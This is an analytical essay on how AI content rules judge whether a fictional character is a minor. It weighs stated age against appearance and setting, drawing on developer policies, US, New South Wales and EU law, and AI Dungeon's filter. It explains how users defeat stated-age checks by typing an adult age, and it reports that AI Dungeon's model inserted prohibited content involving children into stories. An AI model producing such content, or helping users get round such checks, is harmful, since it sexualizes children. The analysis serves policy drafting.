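# Declared Age and Depicted Traits as Criteria in AI Content Rules

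## The three kinds of evidence about a fictional character's age

Companies that offer generative AI, software that produces text or pictures on request, publish rules about what their systems may produce and what customers may ask for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both prohibit sexual content involving minors. When such content shows a real child, an investigator can in principle find the child's date of birth. But much of what these systems produce depicts fictional characters, who have no date of birth to find, and whoever applies the rule must still decide whether those characters are minors.

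A real person of 25 who looks 17 is still 25, so evidence about that person's age can be wrong. A generated character has no actual age, only the words, the picture and what a reader infers from them, so describing the character as "under 18" is an interpretation. If those signs conflict, further investigation cannot settle the character's age.

An author's statement of a character's age is usually good evidence of that age. By convention, authors decide the facts of their fiction, so if a novelist writes that her heroine is thirty, readers accept it. This convention works well enough for most novels, but it is a weaker guide for content rules. The person who supplies the age may have a reason to choose a convenient one, and changing the age in a caption doesn't change what the picture shows. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the stated age should be conclusive.

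### What a reviewer can look at

Evidence about a fictional character's age comes in three kinds. Declared age is an age or adult status stated in words, such as a number, a year of birth or the phrase "an adult". Bodily features are physical signs of age, such as face, height and proportions, in a drawing, photograph, generated image or written description. Contextual cues are signs of age outside the body, including setting, role, relationships, clothing, speech and behaviour. Bodily features and contextual cues together make up a character's depicted traits.

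The three kinds of evidence overlap slightly. A character's school year, for instance, is a contextual cue, but it usually implies an age to within a year or two, which makes it almost as informative as a stated age.

These signs can appear in the prompt, the output, or elsewhere in a long conversation. Some products also let a user store a character profile, a description that the system uses whenever the character appears.

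| Where | Declared age | Bodily features | Contextual cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A number or the word "adult" | Words about face or build | A named place, job or family role |
| Stored profile | An age field or a line of backstory | A written description or reference picture | Occupation, household, relationships |
| Conversation | A remark in one turn, which a later turn may contradict | Details that accumulate over many turns | Events, and how other characters treat this one |
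| Output text | A statement by the narrator or a character | Narrative description | Scene, speech, conduct |
| Output image | Usually absent | Face, height, proportions | Clothing, objects, surroundings |

The last row matters because an image seldom carries a declared age. The age is given in the prompt, profile or caption, and is lost when someone copies the image elsewhere. A reviewer who later sees only the image can judge the character's age only from depicted traits.

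Automated checks divide the evidence along similar lines. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who build products on the company's models, describes a moderation service whose category for sexual content involving people under 18 covers only text. For pictures, OpenAI points developers to separate tools. Some match uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, but this doesn't help with a newly generated character because no earlier copy exists. Others are classifiers, programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar image contains such material. A text check can therefore cover a declared age and a written description, while an image classifier covers visible traits. A conflict between the two may be noticed only if someone compares the results.

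OpenAI does try to bring them together on its own services. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes prompt-level detection, context-aware classifiers, and human experts who review material only after a classifier has flagged it. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the assistant itself can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely has information about safeguards outside it. The available evidence therefore depends on who or what is deciding, so a rule that refers to a character's stated age should specify where the decision-maker should look for that statement.

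The user's age is separate from the character's age, since a verified adult can write about a child. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) concerns how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic restricts its consumer services to adults, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. Neither measure helps determine how old a character is.

### What the developers' policies settle

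Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits fetishizing or sexualizing minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". The current version takes effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents. Anthropic defines a minor as any individual under 18, regardless of jurisdiction, so a user cannot appeal to a lower age in local law. In its guidance for developers, Anthropic restates the ban for "any context, including fiction or roleplay".

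OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, prohibit the sexual abuse, exploitation or sexualization of anyone under 18. They also prohibit child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not AI generated any part of it. The legal definition of CSAM differs by jurisdiction. The policies do not mention fiction. They ban "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", but the phrase appears under the heading for teenagers' use of the products, and it is unclear whether "underaged" describes the user or the character.

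OpenAI addresses fiction in documents other than its usage policies. Its 2025 account of abuse on its services treats fictional stories that place minors in sexual situations as violations of its child safety policies. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real". OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore closer than their usage policies alone suggest. Still, a customer who reads only OpenAI's usage policies will not learn that the ban extends to invented characters, and Anthropic's drafting is better on this point.

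Neither usage policy specifies what evidence establishes a character's age, and neither does Anthropic's guidance for developers or the part of the Model Spec that contains the prohibition. The threshold is 18, but a reviewer cannot determine from that number alone whether a character with no birth date is above or below it. Anthropic's definition also uses the word "individual", which fits a person who has an age better than a character whose age is in dispute.

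The closest thing to a test is an example in the Model Spec, in which a user requests a sexual story about a teacher and a student in the first year of high school. OpenAI wants the model to refuse, but allows it to offer a story without sexual detail instead. The request doesn't state the student's age, but the school year is a contextual cue that is enough to make the character a minor when nothing contradicts it. The example doesn't cover a character whose declared age contradicts such a cue, which is the case where people writing or applying a rule most need help.

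A character's age can matter under Anthropic's policy even though Anthropic bans sexually explicit content in general, regardless of the characters' ages. A text can sexualize a character without depicting a sex act, and then the character's age may decide whether the text breaks the policy. Age also affects the consequences, because Anthropic commits to reporting the CSAM it detects, including AI-generated material, to the authorities, but makes no such commitment about erotica between adults. At OpenAI, age can decide the outcome more directly, because the Model Spec leaves room for erotica in some contexts, such as artistic ones, but prohibits sexual content involving minors, except for non-graphic educational discussion.

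### Rules, standards and their errors

When declared age, bodily features and contextual cues agree, it hardly matters which of them a reviewer consults. When they conflict, the evidence that decides the outcome is the operative criterion. A policy that doesn't name an operative criterion leaves the choice to whichever reviewer, model or program makes the decision.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, separates rules from standards by when their content is settled. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, has its content settled before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content later, when someone decides the case. "A character is a minor if the profile states an age below 18" is a rule. It is also a checkable test, one that different reviewers, or a program, can apply with little room for judgment. "A character is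 a minor if a reasonable viewer would take the character to be under 18" is a standard, and an example of an overall-impression test, in which the reviewer considers all the evidence at once. A rule takes more effort to write and a standard takes more effort at every decision, so a service with a very large number of requests has a reason to prefer rules.

The published policies read like rules, but for fictional characters they function as standards. "Anyone under 18" is a rule when a company applies it to a user who has shown an identity document. For a generated character, it is a standard, because the company has set the age limit but not said how to determine the character's age.

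OpenAI uses "hard rules" to mean boundaries that neither users nor developers can override, unlike its defaults. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a hard rule, but applying it still requires judgment about who is a minor, which the term can obscure. For grey areas, OpenAI uses worked examples close to a boundary and decision rubrics, which are lists of considerations that guide the model "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It compares these tools to case law, which fills in what a written constitution cannot anticipate. On that analogy, the school-year example is a precedent, though so far there are few others like it. OpenAI also argues for more specific guidance because it compresses many judgment calls and reduces variation across similar prompts.

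The philosopher Frederick Schauer's account of rules explains the drawback of specificity. For Schauer, a rule is a generalization that binds even when following it does not serve its purpose. A voting age of 18 excludes some thoughtful seventeen-year-olds and admits some careless adults, and election officials do not reconsider the limit for individual voters at the polling station. Such a rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it omits cases that its purpose gives reason to cover.

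A content rule is over-inclusive when it blocks content that depicts an adult (a wrongful block) and under-inclusive when it allows content that depicts a minor (a missed case). Counting either kind of error requires a prior view of the rule's purpose, because without one nobody can say whether an ambiguous character counts as an adult or a minor.

Standards also produce wrongful blocks and missed cases, but for a different reason. A reviewer applying an overall-impression test can consider everything in the content, so the test's wording seldom forces a bad result. However, two careful reviewers may disagree about the same picture, and a writer cannot know beforehand which of them will get the file. Whether this inconsistency is worse than a rule's predictable mistakes depends partly on the stakes of each kind of error and partly on how people respond to the rule once they know it.

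Writers may game a rule by changing the evidence it checks while keeping the content the rule was meant to stop. The more exactly a rule specifies that evidence, the easier it is to see what to change. This is awkward for the drafter, because the same exactness lets honest writers know where the line is. A standard makes it harder to see what to change, because no single sign decides the outcome, though a writer can still try to alter the general impression.

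### A character with a declared age of 25

Suppose a service allows sexual content when every character is an adult. A piece of sexual content features a character with a declared age of 25, a youthful appearance and a secondary-school setting.

On declared age the character is an adult. Any reviewer will reach that answer, and so will a very short program.

Bodily features do not reliably establish a character's age. Many people in their mid-twenties look youthful, and one reviewer may guess 17 where another guesses 22. A rule that judges age by appearance therefore needs a default outcome for cases where the evidence is unclear, and in those cases the default will affect the decision more than the character's appearance does.

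The secondary school setting suggests that the character is a minor, because most people in a secondary school are pupils and most pupils are under 18. But the setting is not conclusive without the character's role, which the bare description does not include. The character could be a 25-year-old teacher.

The character passes if the rule goes by declared age. If a secondary-school setting is enough by itself to make a character a minor, the rule blocks the same character. Under an overall-impression test, the reviewer has to weigh the three attributes against one another and could defend either result.

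These attributes also don't show whether blocking the story or allowing it would be the error. They could describe a young-looking teacher whom the story treats as an adult throughout, and blocking that story would be a wrongful block. They could also describe a character who is a pupil in every respect except the stated age, and allowing that story would be a missed case. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs further evidence, such as the character's role and how other characters behave towards them. Each addition makes the decision depend more on the content and harder to reduce to a test that a program could run.

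The outcome also depends on where the evidence appears. Suppose the age appears only in a stored profile, the school only in the conversation, and the youthful face only in a generated image. A check of the profile would show an adult, and an image classifier would have no access to the stated age. Only a reviewer who sees all three can tell that they conflict.

The published policies do not resolve this case. The Model Spec's example could equally support the view that a school context outweighs a declared age, since OpenAI treats the context as sufficient by itself, or the view that the context was sufficient only because the request contained no declared age. Anthropic plainly prohibits the sexualization of fictional minors, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the prohibition applies to this character.

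## Deciding what the rule is meant to prevent

Whether a declared age of 25 should outweigh a secondary-school setting depends on what the rule is for. If the aim is to protect real children from abuse, the relevant evidence is the actual age of anyone who took part in making the picture, or a likeness to a real child. If the aim is to stop people from sexualizing children as a class, the relevant evidence is what the content depicts. A rule aimed at a market in such material also has to take account of how people advertise and describe it.

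Legislators have pursued all of these aims, sometimes in one statute, and the US Supreme Court has twice had to decide whether the aim justified the test. Their experience is useful to a company drafting its own rule, even though the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, restricts only the government. A company may refuse to generate material that Congress could not ban. But a wrongful block harms a novelist about as much whether a company or the government imposes it, so the free-expression arguments made in court are still worth considering.

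### Protecting real children

US federal law has two tests that fit this purpose closely. The statutory definition of "child pornography" published by GovInfo covers visual depictions whose production involves a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and depictions created or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to do so. The US Code (2001) defines an identifiable minor as someone recognizable as an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark. The person must have been a minor when the image was made or altered, or the maker must have used an image of the person as a minor. Prosecutors do not have to prove the minor's actual identity.

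Both tests depend on a fact outside the picture. A photograph of a real 25-year-old who looks 17 satisfies neither test. A generated picture with a real 15-year-old's recognizable face satisfies the likeness test, regardless of the age declared in the caption.

The fictional character with a declared age of 25 is not based on a real person, so the maker could not have used a real child and viewers could not recognize one. A rule that covers only real children would allow the content without resolving the conflict between the stated age and the school. Youthful appearance would matter only as a clue that a real child might be involved.

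That clue used to be reliable. When Congress revised the law in 2003, it found no substantial evidence that the images then in circulation came from anything but the abuse of real children, since virtual imaging was prohibitively expensive. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008) recounts this finding and Congress's concern that new technology and repeated copying could make it nearly impossible to prove that a particular image showed a real child.

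Generative AI has removed the cost barrier to making realistic images, so a realistic picture is now weaker evidence than it was in 2003 that anyone abused a child to make it. But investigators also face more pictures whose origin they cannot establish, which strengthens the practical case for an appearance test, since it does not require them to establish origin. Drafters who adopt the test for this reason should acknowledge that it will prohibit many images made without a victim.

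Likeness is an imperfect test as well. A generated face can resemble a real child by coincidence, or combine several children's features so that none of them is recognizable. The test is also of little use for prose, since a writer who invents a character hasn't used a real child or copied one's face.

Rules tied to real abuse attract the fewest free-expression objections, but they still attract some. In *Williams*, the justices discussed documentary footage of soldiers assaulting children. They accepted that a film-maker could challenge the law as applied to such footage, and that a court would then weigh the footage's educational value against the further harm that circulating it does to the children shown.

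Anthropic and OpenAI both extend their bans to fictional characters, so neither ban can be meant only to protect identifiable children. Neither company can rely on actual age or likeness alone to apply its ban.

### Preventing the sexualization of children as a class

One argument for covering invented characters is that sexual depictions of children make child abuse seem more acceptable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, relies on this argument in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs where EU legislators give their reasons. It counts "wholly or partially synthetic material" as a grave threat to children and argues that AI systems producing abuse material risk normalizing, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against them. On this view, the harm comes from presenting a child as a sexual object, whether or not a child posed for the picture,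 and the evidence for that is in the depiction.

Depiction, however, includes bodily features, contextual cues and, in a story, the declared age, because the narrator's statement is part of what the reader learns about the character. The rule's purpose gives a drafter reason to ignore models and birth certificates, but no way to rank the remaining signs.

A declared age should probably count for more when it makes a character a child than when it makes the character an adult. A sexual story that gives a character's age as 14 sexualizes a child even if the body described is an adult's. If a story gives the age as 25 but presents a child in every other respect, readers still encounter a sexualized child.

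Free-expression objections to this purpose are stronger. Serious novels and films deal with adolescent sexuality, and adult actors often play teenagers. The supposed harm is also less direct. A photograph of abuse records an injury to a particular child, and circulating it adds to that injury. With an invented character, the claim is that the material affects the audience's attitudes and conduct, which is much harder to verify. "Sexualizing" is also a vague term, so a nervous reviewer may apply it to any frank treatment of growing up.

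A defender of the broader rule can answer that it restricts sexual treatment but still allows the subject. In OpenAI's school example, the model may still offer a story without sexual detail. This answer is reasonable for a service that generates erotica on request, where a user who is wrongly blocked usually loses one version of a scene. It's less persuasive for a tool that novelists use to edit finished manuscripts, where the rule may block a passage that is essential to the book.

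Supporters of a rule based only on depiction may also overlook that it does not exclude a photograph of a real 16-year-old who looks like an adult and is in an adult setting. A service that accepts uploaded photographs therefore needs a separate test for real children, however strict it is about fictional ones.

### Suppressing a market

Someone who offers to trade images of a child can keep a market going even if the images turn out to show adults, or don't exist. A rule meant to prevent that can treat the offer itself as evidence. On a generative service, the equivalent evidence would be the title of a shared picture, the public description of a character, or a user's typed request.

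It is disputed whether generated images enlarge the market. If buyers accept them as substitutes, producers have less reason to abuse real children. If the images instead attract new buyers, the market grows, and if they make real images harder to identify, it becomes harder to police. Few drafters will have enough information about buyers to settle this, and a rule about presentation is easier to defend when it doesn't depend on the answer.

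Presentation is also a poor guide to content. Traders can leave material unlabelled, and someone can attach a lurid label to a harmless picture. In US law, the second problem arose first.

### The 1996 Act and why half of it failed

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 combined all of these kinds of evidence. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* lists the four categories in its definition:

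- visual depictions of minors engaging in sexually explicit conduct;
- depictions that are, or appear to be, of a minor doing so;
- depictions created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to do so;
- depictions that someone advertises, promotes, presents, describes or distributes in a manner that "conveys the impression" that they show a minor doing so.

The "appears to be" clause made apparent age sufficient. It covered computer-generated images made without actors, as well as films with youthful-looking adult actors. The "conveys the impression" clause went further in one respect, because the description of the material was enough even if the material showed no one who looked like a minor.

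According to the O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the challengers to these two clauses were a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, the publisher of a book advocating the nudist lifestyle, a painter of nudes and a photographer who specialized in erotic images. None was an obvious trader in abuse material, but an "appears to be" test gives people like these a reason to worry about every young-looking adult they depict.

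In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down both clauses as overbroad, meaning that they prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech along with speech the government may lawfully prohibit. The clauses failed for different reasons, which *Williams* later summarized.

The Court held that the justification for banning this category of speech, protecting the children used to produce it, does not apply to material produced without children. The phrase "appears to be" therefore did not fit the law's purpose. Appearance may be good evidence of how old a character seems, but it does not show whether a child was used in production.

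The "conveys the impression" clause failed because a person could face prosecution for possessing something unobjectionable that somebody else had advertised as child pornography. The clause classified material by how someone had promoted it, and the classification stayed with the material afterwards. A company would repeat this mistake if it permanently blocked a picture for every user because one user had once posted it under a suggestive title.

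### What Congress put in their place

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) said its version of the bill was meant to restore the government's ability to prosecute these offences successfully. That version included an affirmative defence, which shifts part of the burden of proof from the prosecution to the accused.

The current definition replaces "appears to be" with a narrower phrase. It covers digital and computer-generated images that show a minor in such conduct or are "indistinguishable from" images of a minor. Under the US Code's *Definitions for chapter*, an image meets the "indistinguishable" test only if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The test does not apply to drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings.

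This is still an impression test, but the viewer must now form two impressions, that the person is under 18 and that the person is real. The test excludes cartoon characters, however young they look, but can cover a photorealistic generated image even though no real child exists. Covering such images is in tension with the reasoning of *Free Speech Coalition*, and the best justification for it is the difficulty of proof that worried Congress. *Williams* did not settle the matter because it involved a challenge to another provision.

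A separate federal offence, *18 USC 1466A*, covers obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children, including drawings. Obscene speech, which the Court describes as sexually explicit material that violates fundamental notions of decency, has no First Amendment protection, whether the children depicted are actual or virtual. But obscenity is a judgment about the material, so it does not help determine how old a drawn character is.

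Congress replaced the "conveys the impression" clause with an offence of pandering and solicitation. It applies to anyone who knowingly advertises, promotes, presents, distributes or solicits material in a way that reflects the belief, or is "intended to cause another to believe", that the material depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The supposed depiction must either be obscene or show an actual minor.

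### What *Williams* upheld

Michael Williams offered to trade images of abuse in a public internet chat room where a Secret Service agent was present. He pleaded guilty but reserved the right to challenge the pandering charge, and a federal appeals court found the pandering provision both overbroad and vague. The Supreme Court upheld the provision in 2008 by seven votes to two (Media Coalition, *553 U.S. 285 (2008)*).

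The majority read the offence narrowly. The accused must act knowingly, and the words must accompany or seek to bring about a transfer of material from one person to another, so the offence does not cover abstract advocacy. Under the "reflects the belief" wording, the speaker must hold the belief and show it in a way that a reasonable person would understand. Under the "intended to cause another to believe" wording, the speaker must intend the listener to believe it.

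On this reading, no illegal picture has to exist. Someone who tries to obtain child pornography from an undercover agent commits the offence even if the agent has none, and so does someone who offers virtual images as pictures of real children. The Court compared a trader who mistakes virtual images for real ones to a person who sells a different substance believing it is an illegal drug. Unlike the 1996 law, this one does not extend responsibility from the person who makes the offer to whoever later holds the picture.

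Justice Souter dissented, joined by Justice Ginsburg. As the majority describes the dissent, it accused Congress of evading the protection of virtual images by prohibiting proposals to trade them when it could not prohibit the images themselves. The majority replied that the offence requires the speaker to believe, or to want the listener to believe, that the children are real. It said simulated material would remain "as available as ever" if people offered and sought it as simulated.

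That answer may satisfy the First Amendment, but a company should be careful about copying it. Under the "actual minor" part of the offence, honestly labelling an image as computer-generated defeats the charge. In a rule meant to prevent the sexualization of children, the same label would excuse the content the rule is supposed to stop. The pandering offence suits a rule concerned with real children and the trade in their images, but it is of little use for deciding the age of an admittedly fictional character.

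Publishers and film distributors worried that marketing lawful mainstream works could become illegal. Some members of Media Coalition argued in a brief that expanding the pandering doctrine could have this effect. Other groups pointed to advertisements for Hollywood films in which underage characters have sex. The Court thought it implausible that a reputable distributor would believe such a film showed real children having sex on camera, or would want customers to believe it. Much of the protection for these advertisements comes from the requirement of belief or intent, and a rule that reacts to words in an advertisement without considering intent would lose that protection.

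The most useful part of *Williams* for a drafter may be its treatment of vagueness. The appeals court had been troubled by close cases. The Supreme Court answered that close cases arise under almost any statute, and that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not when a clearly stated fact is hard to prove. The Court gave "annoying" and "indecent" as examples of words that had made earlier laws vague because they had no settled meaning.

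By that distinction, the published AI policies look weak, because "is a minor" does not identify a fact about a fictional character. Whether an ordinary viewer would take the character to be under 18 is a question of fact, so a reviewer applying that test would know what to decide, even though viewers will still disagree about some characters.

### New South Wales: three routes to one finding

In the Australian state of New South Wales, the *Crimes Act 1900* defines child abuse material by reference to a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child", with "child" meaning a person under 16. This wording avoids a choice between kinds of evidence. It dates from the *Crimes Amendment (Child Pornography and Abuse Material) Act 2010*.

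"Is" refers to actual age. "Appears to be" most naturally covers bodily features, and "implied to be" can cover contextual cues or a declared age. Any one of these is enough for the rule to apply, so evidence that a character is a child prevails over evidence that the character is an adult. The rule therefore applies to our character, despite the declared age of 25, if the face looks under 16 or the story implies that the character is under 16.

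A school setting is weaker evidence that a character is under 16 than that the character is under 18, because many secondary-school pupils are 16 or 17. A company that borrows this formula but keeps an age limit of 18 instead of 16 will therefore get different results from the same wording.

The formula applies to material that "depicts or describes" a person, and the Act also covers representations of a person. It can therefore cover drawings and prose, as the conviction of the novelist Lauren Mastrosa showed. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 91FB Crimes Act 1900*, Australian federal law sets the age limit at 18 and uses "appears to be" for material that depicts a person and "implied to be" for material that describes one. The federal wording for depictions does not mention implication, although a picture's setting can imply an age when the face is ambiguous.

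Three alternative routes will produce many wrongful blocks unless another requirement limits them. New South Wales also requires that reasonable persons would regard the treatment as offensive in all the circumstances. This judgment takes into account accepted standards of morality and decency, any literary, artistic, educational or journalistic merit, and the general character of the material, such as a medical purpose.

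Under the statute, a character easily counts as a child, and the harder judgment is whether the material is offensive. An author can be fairly sure that a youthful character will count as a child but still be unable to predict whether a court will find enough merit in the book. This may be worse for free expression than uncertainty about age, because reasonable people disagree even more about artistic merit. A company that copied the three routes but left out the merit factors would have a rule as broad as the law without the law's main safeguard.

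### The European Union: from pictures to systems

EU criminal law also relies on appearance, as do the impression tests used in the UK and Canada. Directive 2011/93/EU, on child sexual abuse, sets goals that each member state must meet in its national law. It defines a child as anyone under 18. It covers material that visually depicts a child or "any person appearing to be a child" in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, as well as "realistic images" of a child in such conduct.

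The "appearing to be" category covers adults who look young, much as the 1996 US clause did. But the directive lets member states decide whether its offences apply when the person was in fact 18 or over, so an adult's actual age can rule out an offence in one country but not in another.

The directive's wording leaves a gap for generated characters. The "appearing to be" category applies to a person, and a wholly generated character is not obviously a person. The "realistic images" category fits generated content better, but it requires an image of a child, which the directive also defines in terms of a person's age. A photorealistic character who could be 17 or 22 may fall into one category or neither, depending on how a court reads "person".

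The amended AI Act relies on that wording, so it now directly affects AI companies. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates material or performance as the 2011 directive defines them. The ban has no age test of its own and applies from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since the directive's definition concerns visual material and performances, a purely written story appears to fall outside the ban, although the developers' own policies would cover it.

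The same Act also bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an "identifiable natural person" without that person's consent. This ban has a different purpose, so it requires different evidence. The recitals exclude cartoonish depictions and material that shows no identifiable person. A declared age does not determine whether this ban applies, because the test is who the person is and whether they consented. The ban on child abuse material applies even without an identifiable victim and regardless of consent.

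Both purposes can apply to the same picture. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti et al., 2025) discusses a similar overlap in EU criminal law. A 2024 directive against the non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated images extends to girls, so it may cover conduct that the 2011 directive already covers. A manipulated picture of a real 16-year-old could breach one law because of her age and the other because she did not consent.

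The AI Act ban applies to a company supplying a system if the system's intended purpose is to generate prohibited material. It also applies if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Producing one prohibited picture does not by itself bring a system under the ban. A business or other deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating the material. National law can allow exceptions, such as for criminal investigations or for testing whether a system complies.

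Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. An image generator that checked only the declared age would have trouble meeting that standard, because the definition of a prohibited image depends on what the image shows, and anyone can enter a different age.

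EU legislators accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression but argue that the interference is proportionate, partly because providers of general-purpose systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects on behalf of digital-rights groups that the new bans were rushed and went through the wrong process, when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. This objection doesn't settle whether appearance is the right test, but haste may help explain why the ban reuses a 2011 definition that fits generated characters poorly.

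That definition may change. A 2024 draft from the Council of the EU kept "appearing to be a child" and added "reproductions or representations" to the category of realistic images. Parliament and the Council agreed on a revised directive in 2026. Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse* reports that the directive would criminalize designing, adapting or distributing AI systems intended to generate such material. The agreement still needed formal adoption when EUbusiness described it, so a company drafting a rule for EU users should check the final definition before copying the current one.

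A company with several of these purposes should write a separate test for each, as the US definition does for real, identifiable and realistic minors. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds no real victim may conclude that the content is allowed.

| Purpose | Matching evidence | What that evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the abuse of real children in production | Actual age of anyone who took part | Characters with no model; images whose origin nobody can trace |
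| Protecting a real child's likeness | A recognizable face or other distinguishing feature | Invented faces, untraceable composites and most characters in prose |
| Preventing the sexualization of children as a class | Depiction: bodily features, contextual cues and any statement that the character is a child | Real minors who look like adults and appear in adult settings |
| Suppressing a market | The content together with its title, description, advertisement or request | Unlabelled or innocently labelled material; if the test requires a claim that the child is real, openly fictional material too |

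## Writing a test based on stated age

A fictional character's declared age is the easiest sign of age for a person or a program to check. The company can explain its decision by pointing to a line of text, and the user can see whether the company has misread it. Prose may contain little other evidence of age, since a story need not describe anyone's face.

Declared age also helps honest writers. Someone writing about a small, young-looking woman can make clear that she is an adult by saying she is thirty. If the rule ignored declared age, the writer would have to describe her body in more detail to establish that.

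The main weakness of this test is that the person whose request is under review supplies the evidence. Websites have the same problem when they ask visitors their age. *Grok by xAI*, Common Sense Media's review of the Grok chatbot, criticizes it for requiring only a self-reported birthdate at sign-up, which children can easily get past. A company that doubts a user's birthdate can ask for an identity document, but no such document exists for a character.

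### Why a stated 15 should count for more than a stated 25

A stated adult age is stronger evidence that a character is an adult when few requests depicting minors include one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 1,000 requests for sexual content about young-looking characters, and a careful reader of the full texts would say that 100 of them depict minors. At first, few people know how the rule works. An adult age appears in 855 of the 900 requests about adults and in 10 of the 100 about minors. About 1 in 87 requests with a stated adult age depicts a minor, compared with 1 in 10 of all requests, so the statement is quite informative.

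Then people learn that stating an adult age gets a request through. Typing one takes no effort, so it now appears in 95 of the 100 requests that depict minors. Of the 950 requests that state an adult age, 95 depict a minor. That is 10 per cent, the same as among all 1,000 requests, so the reviewer can no longer use the stated age to judge whether a request is likely to depict a minor.

A stated age of 15 doesn't lose its value in this way. It leads to a refusal, so a requester whose character is an adult has almost no reason to write it. Courts similarly give extra credence to a statement that damages the person who made it. The requester's incentives are thus a reason to count a stated minor age more heavily, separate from the purpose of preventing the sexualization of children.

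A rule can therefore let a stated minor age decide the case, while giving a stated adult age little weight on its own. A stated age of 15 remains reliable, but people will state such ages less often once they know the consequence, so the first part of the rule will likely catch fewer cases over time.

The order of statements matters too. If a user says a character is 16, receives a refusal and then changes the age to 18, the new age is very weak evidence because the refusal gave the user a reason to change it. The earlier age should stand for that character unless the story has moved forward in time. This will sometimes be unfair to a user who mistyped, but they can easily start a new story.

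### Numbers without context

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In early 2021 its developer, Latitude, depended on OpenAI's models. According to a press report from that year, preserved in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI found that some players' text was causing the game to generate sexual encounters involving children, and asked Latitude to act immediately. According to Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either build a filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's filters, which did not allow sex or fantasy violence. Latitude built its own, and now calls the result rushed and poorly executed.

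Players complained that they could no longer mention an "8-year-old laptop", an example that also appears in TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored*. A program that looks for a low number beside "year-old" without checking what the number describes would make this mistake, though the complaints don't establish that the filter worked this way.

Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported a different kind of wrongful block. A player whose character was a mother found that the game would not let her hug her children goodbye before work. A finding that the children were minors would have been correct, but the scene had no sexual content. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that such flags were errors. Players also posted examples of stories that the filter should have stopped but had let through despite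 the extra blocking.

A number is useful only if it gives the sexualized character's age at the time of the scene. A forty-year-old narrator may recall being nine. A character born in 2010 is 16 in a story set in 2026 and 30 in one set in 2040. A love story about two adults may mention that one of them has a ten-year-old daughter. To handle such cases, a program or a reviewer has to read well beyond the number, which adds work to an otherwise simple test.

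At Latitude, that reading intruded on players' privacy. Staff reviewed stories that the system had flagged, including private ones, and players objected strongly. Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021. That same month, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), it introduced a new approach that reduced over-blocking while preserving its access to OpenAI's model. By then Latitude had lost considerable goodwill. The app's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 after the April update, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The rating doesn't separate anger about wrongful blocks from anger about strangers reading private stories.

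AI Dungeon also exposed a gap in the argument from incentives. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune its model (train it further for the game). Latitude later found unsafe material in OpenAI's base model too. As a result, the game put prohibited content into the stories of players who had not written it, and some of those players were banned. If a model states, unprompted, that a character is 15, the statement is not an admission by the user. The company should still block the content because it depicts a minor, but it should find out who wrote the statement before penalizing anyone.

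### "Teenage" and "girl"

Some words suggest an age without specifying it. xAI addressed two of them in its published safety instructions for its chatbot, Grok. FindLaw dates the text to November 2025, and the GitHub user pre63 posted a copy, *Safety Instructions*, the following month. In that copy, xAI instructs the model to "assume good intent" and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, giving as its first example that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". xAI also prohibits child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", but the instruction to refuse applies to queries that "clearly intend" a prohibited activity.

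The line about age is literally true, since people of 18 and 19 are both teenagers and adults, and many speakers call grown women girls. But five of the seven teenage years fall below 18, so "teenage" without a number is evidence, though not proof, that someone is a minor. By listing the word among those that should not prompt a worst-case assumption, xAI in effect made adulthood the default when age is ambiguous. "Girl" is weaker evidence of age, so a drafter need not treat the two words the same way.

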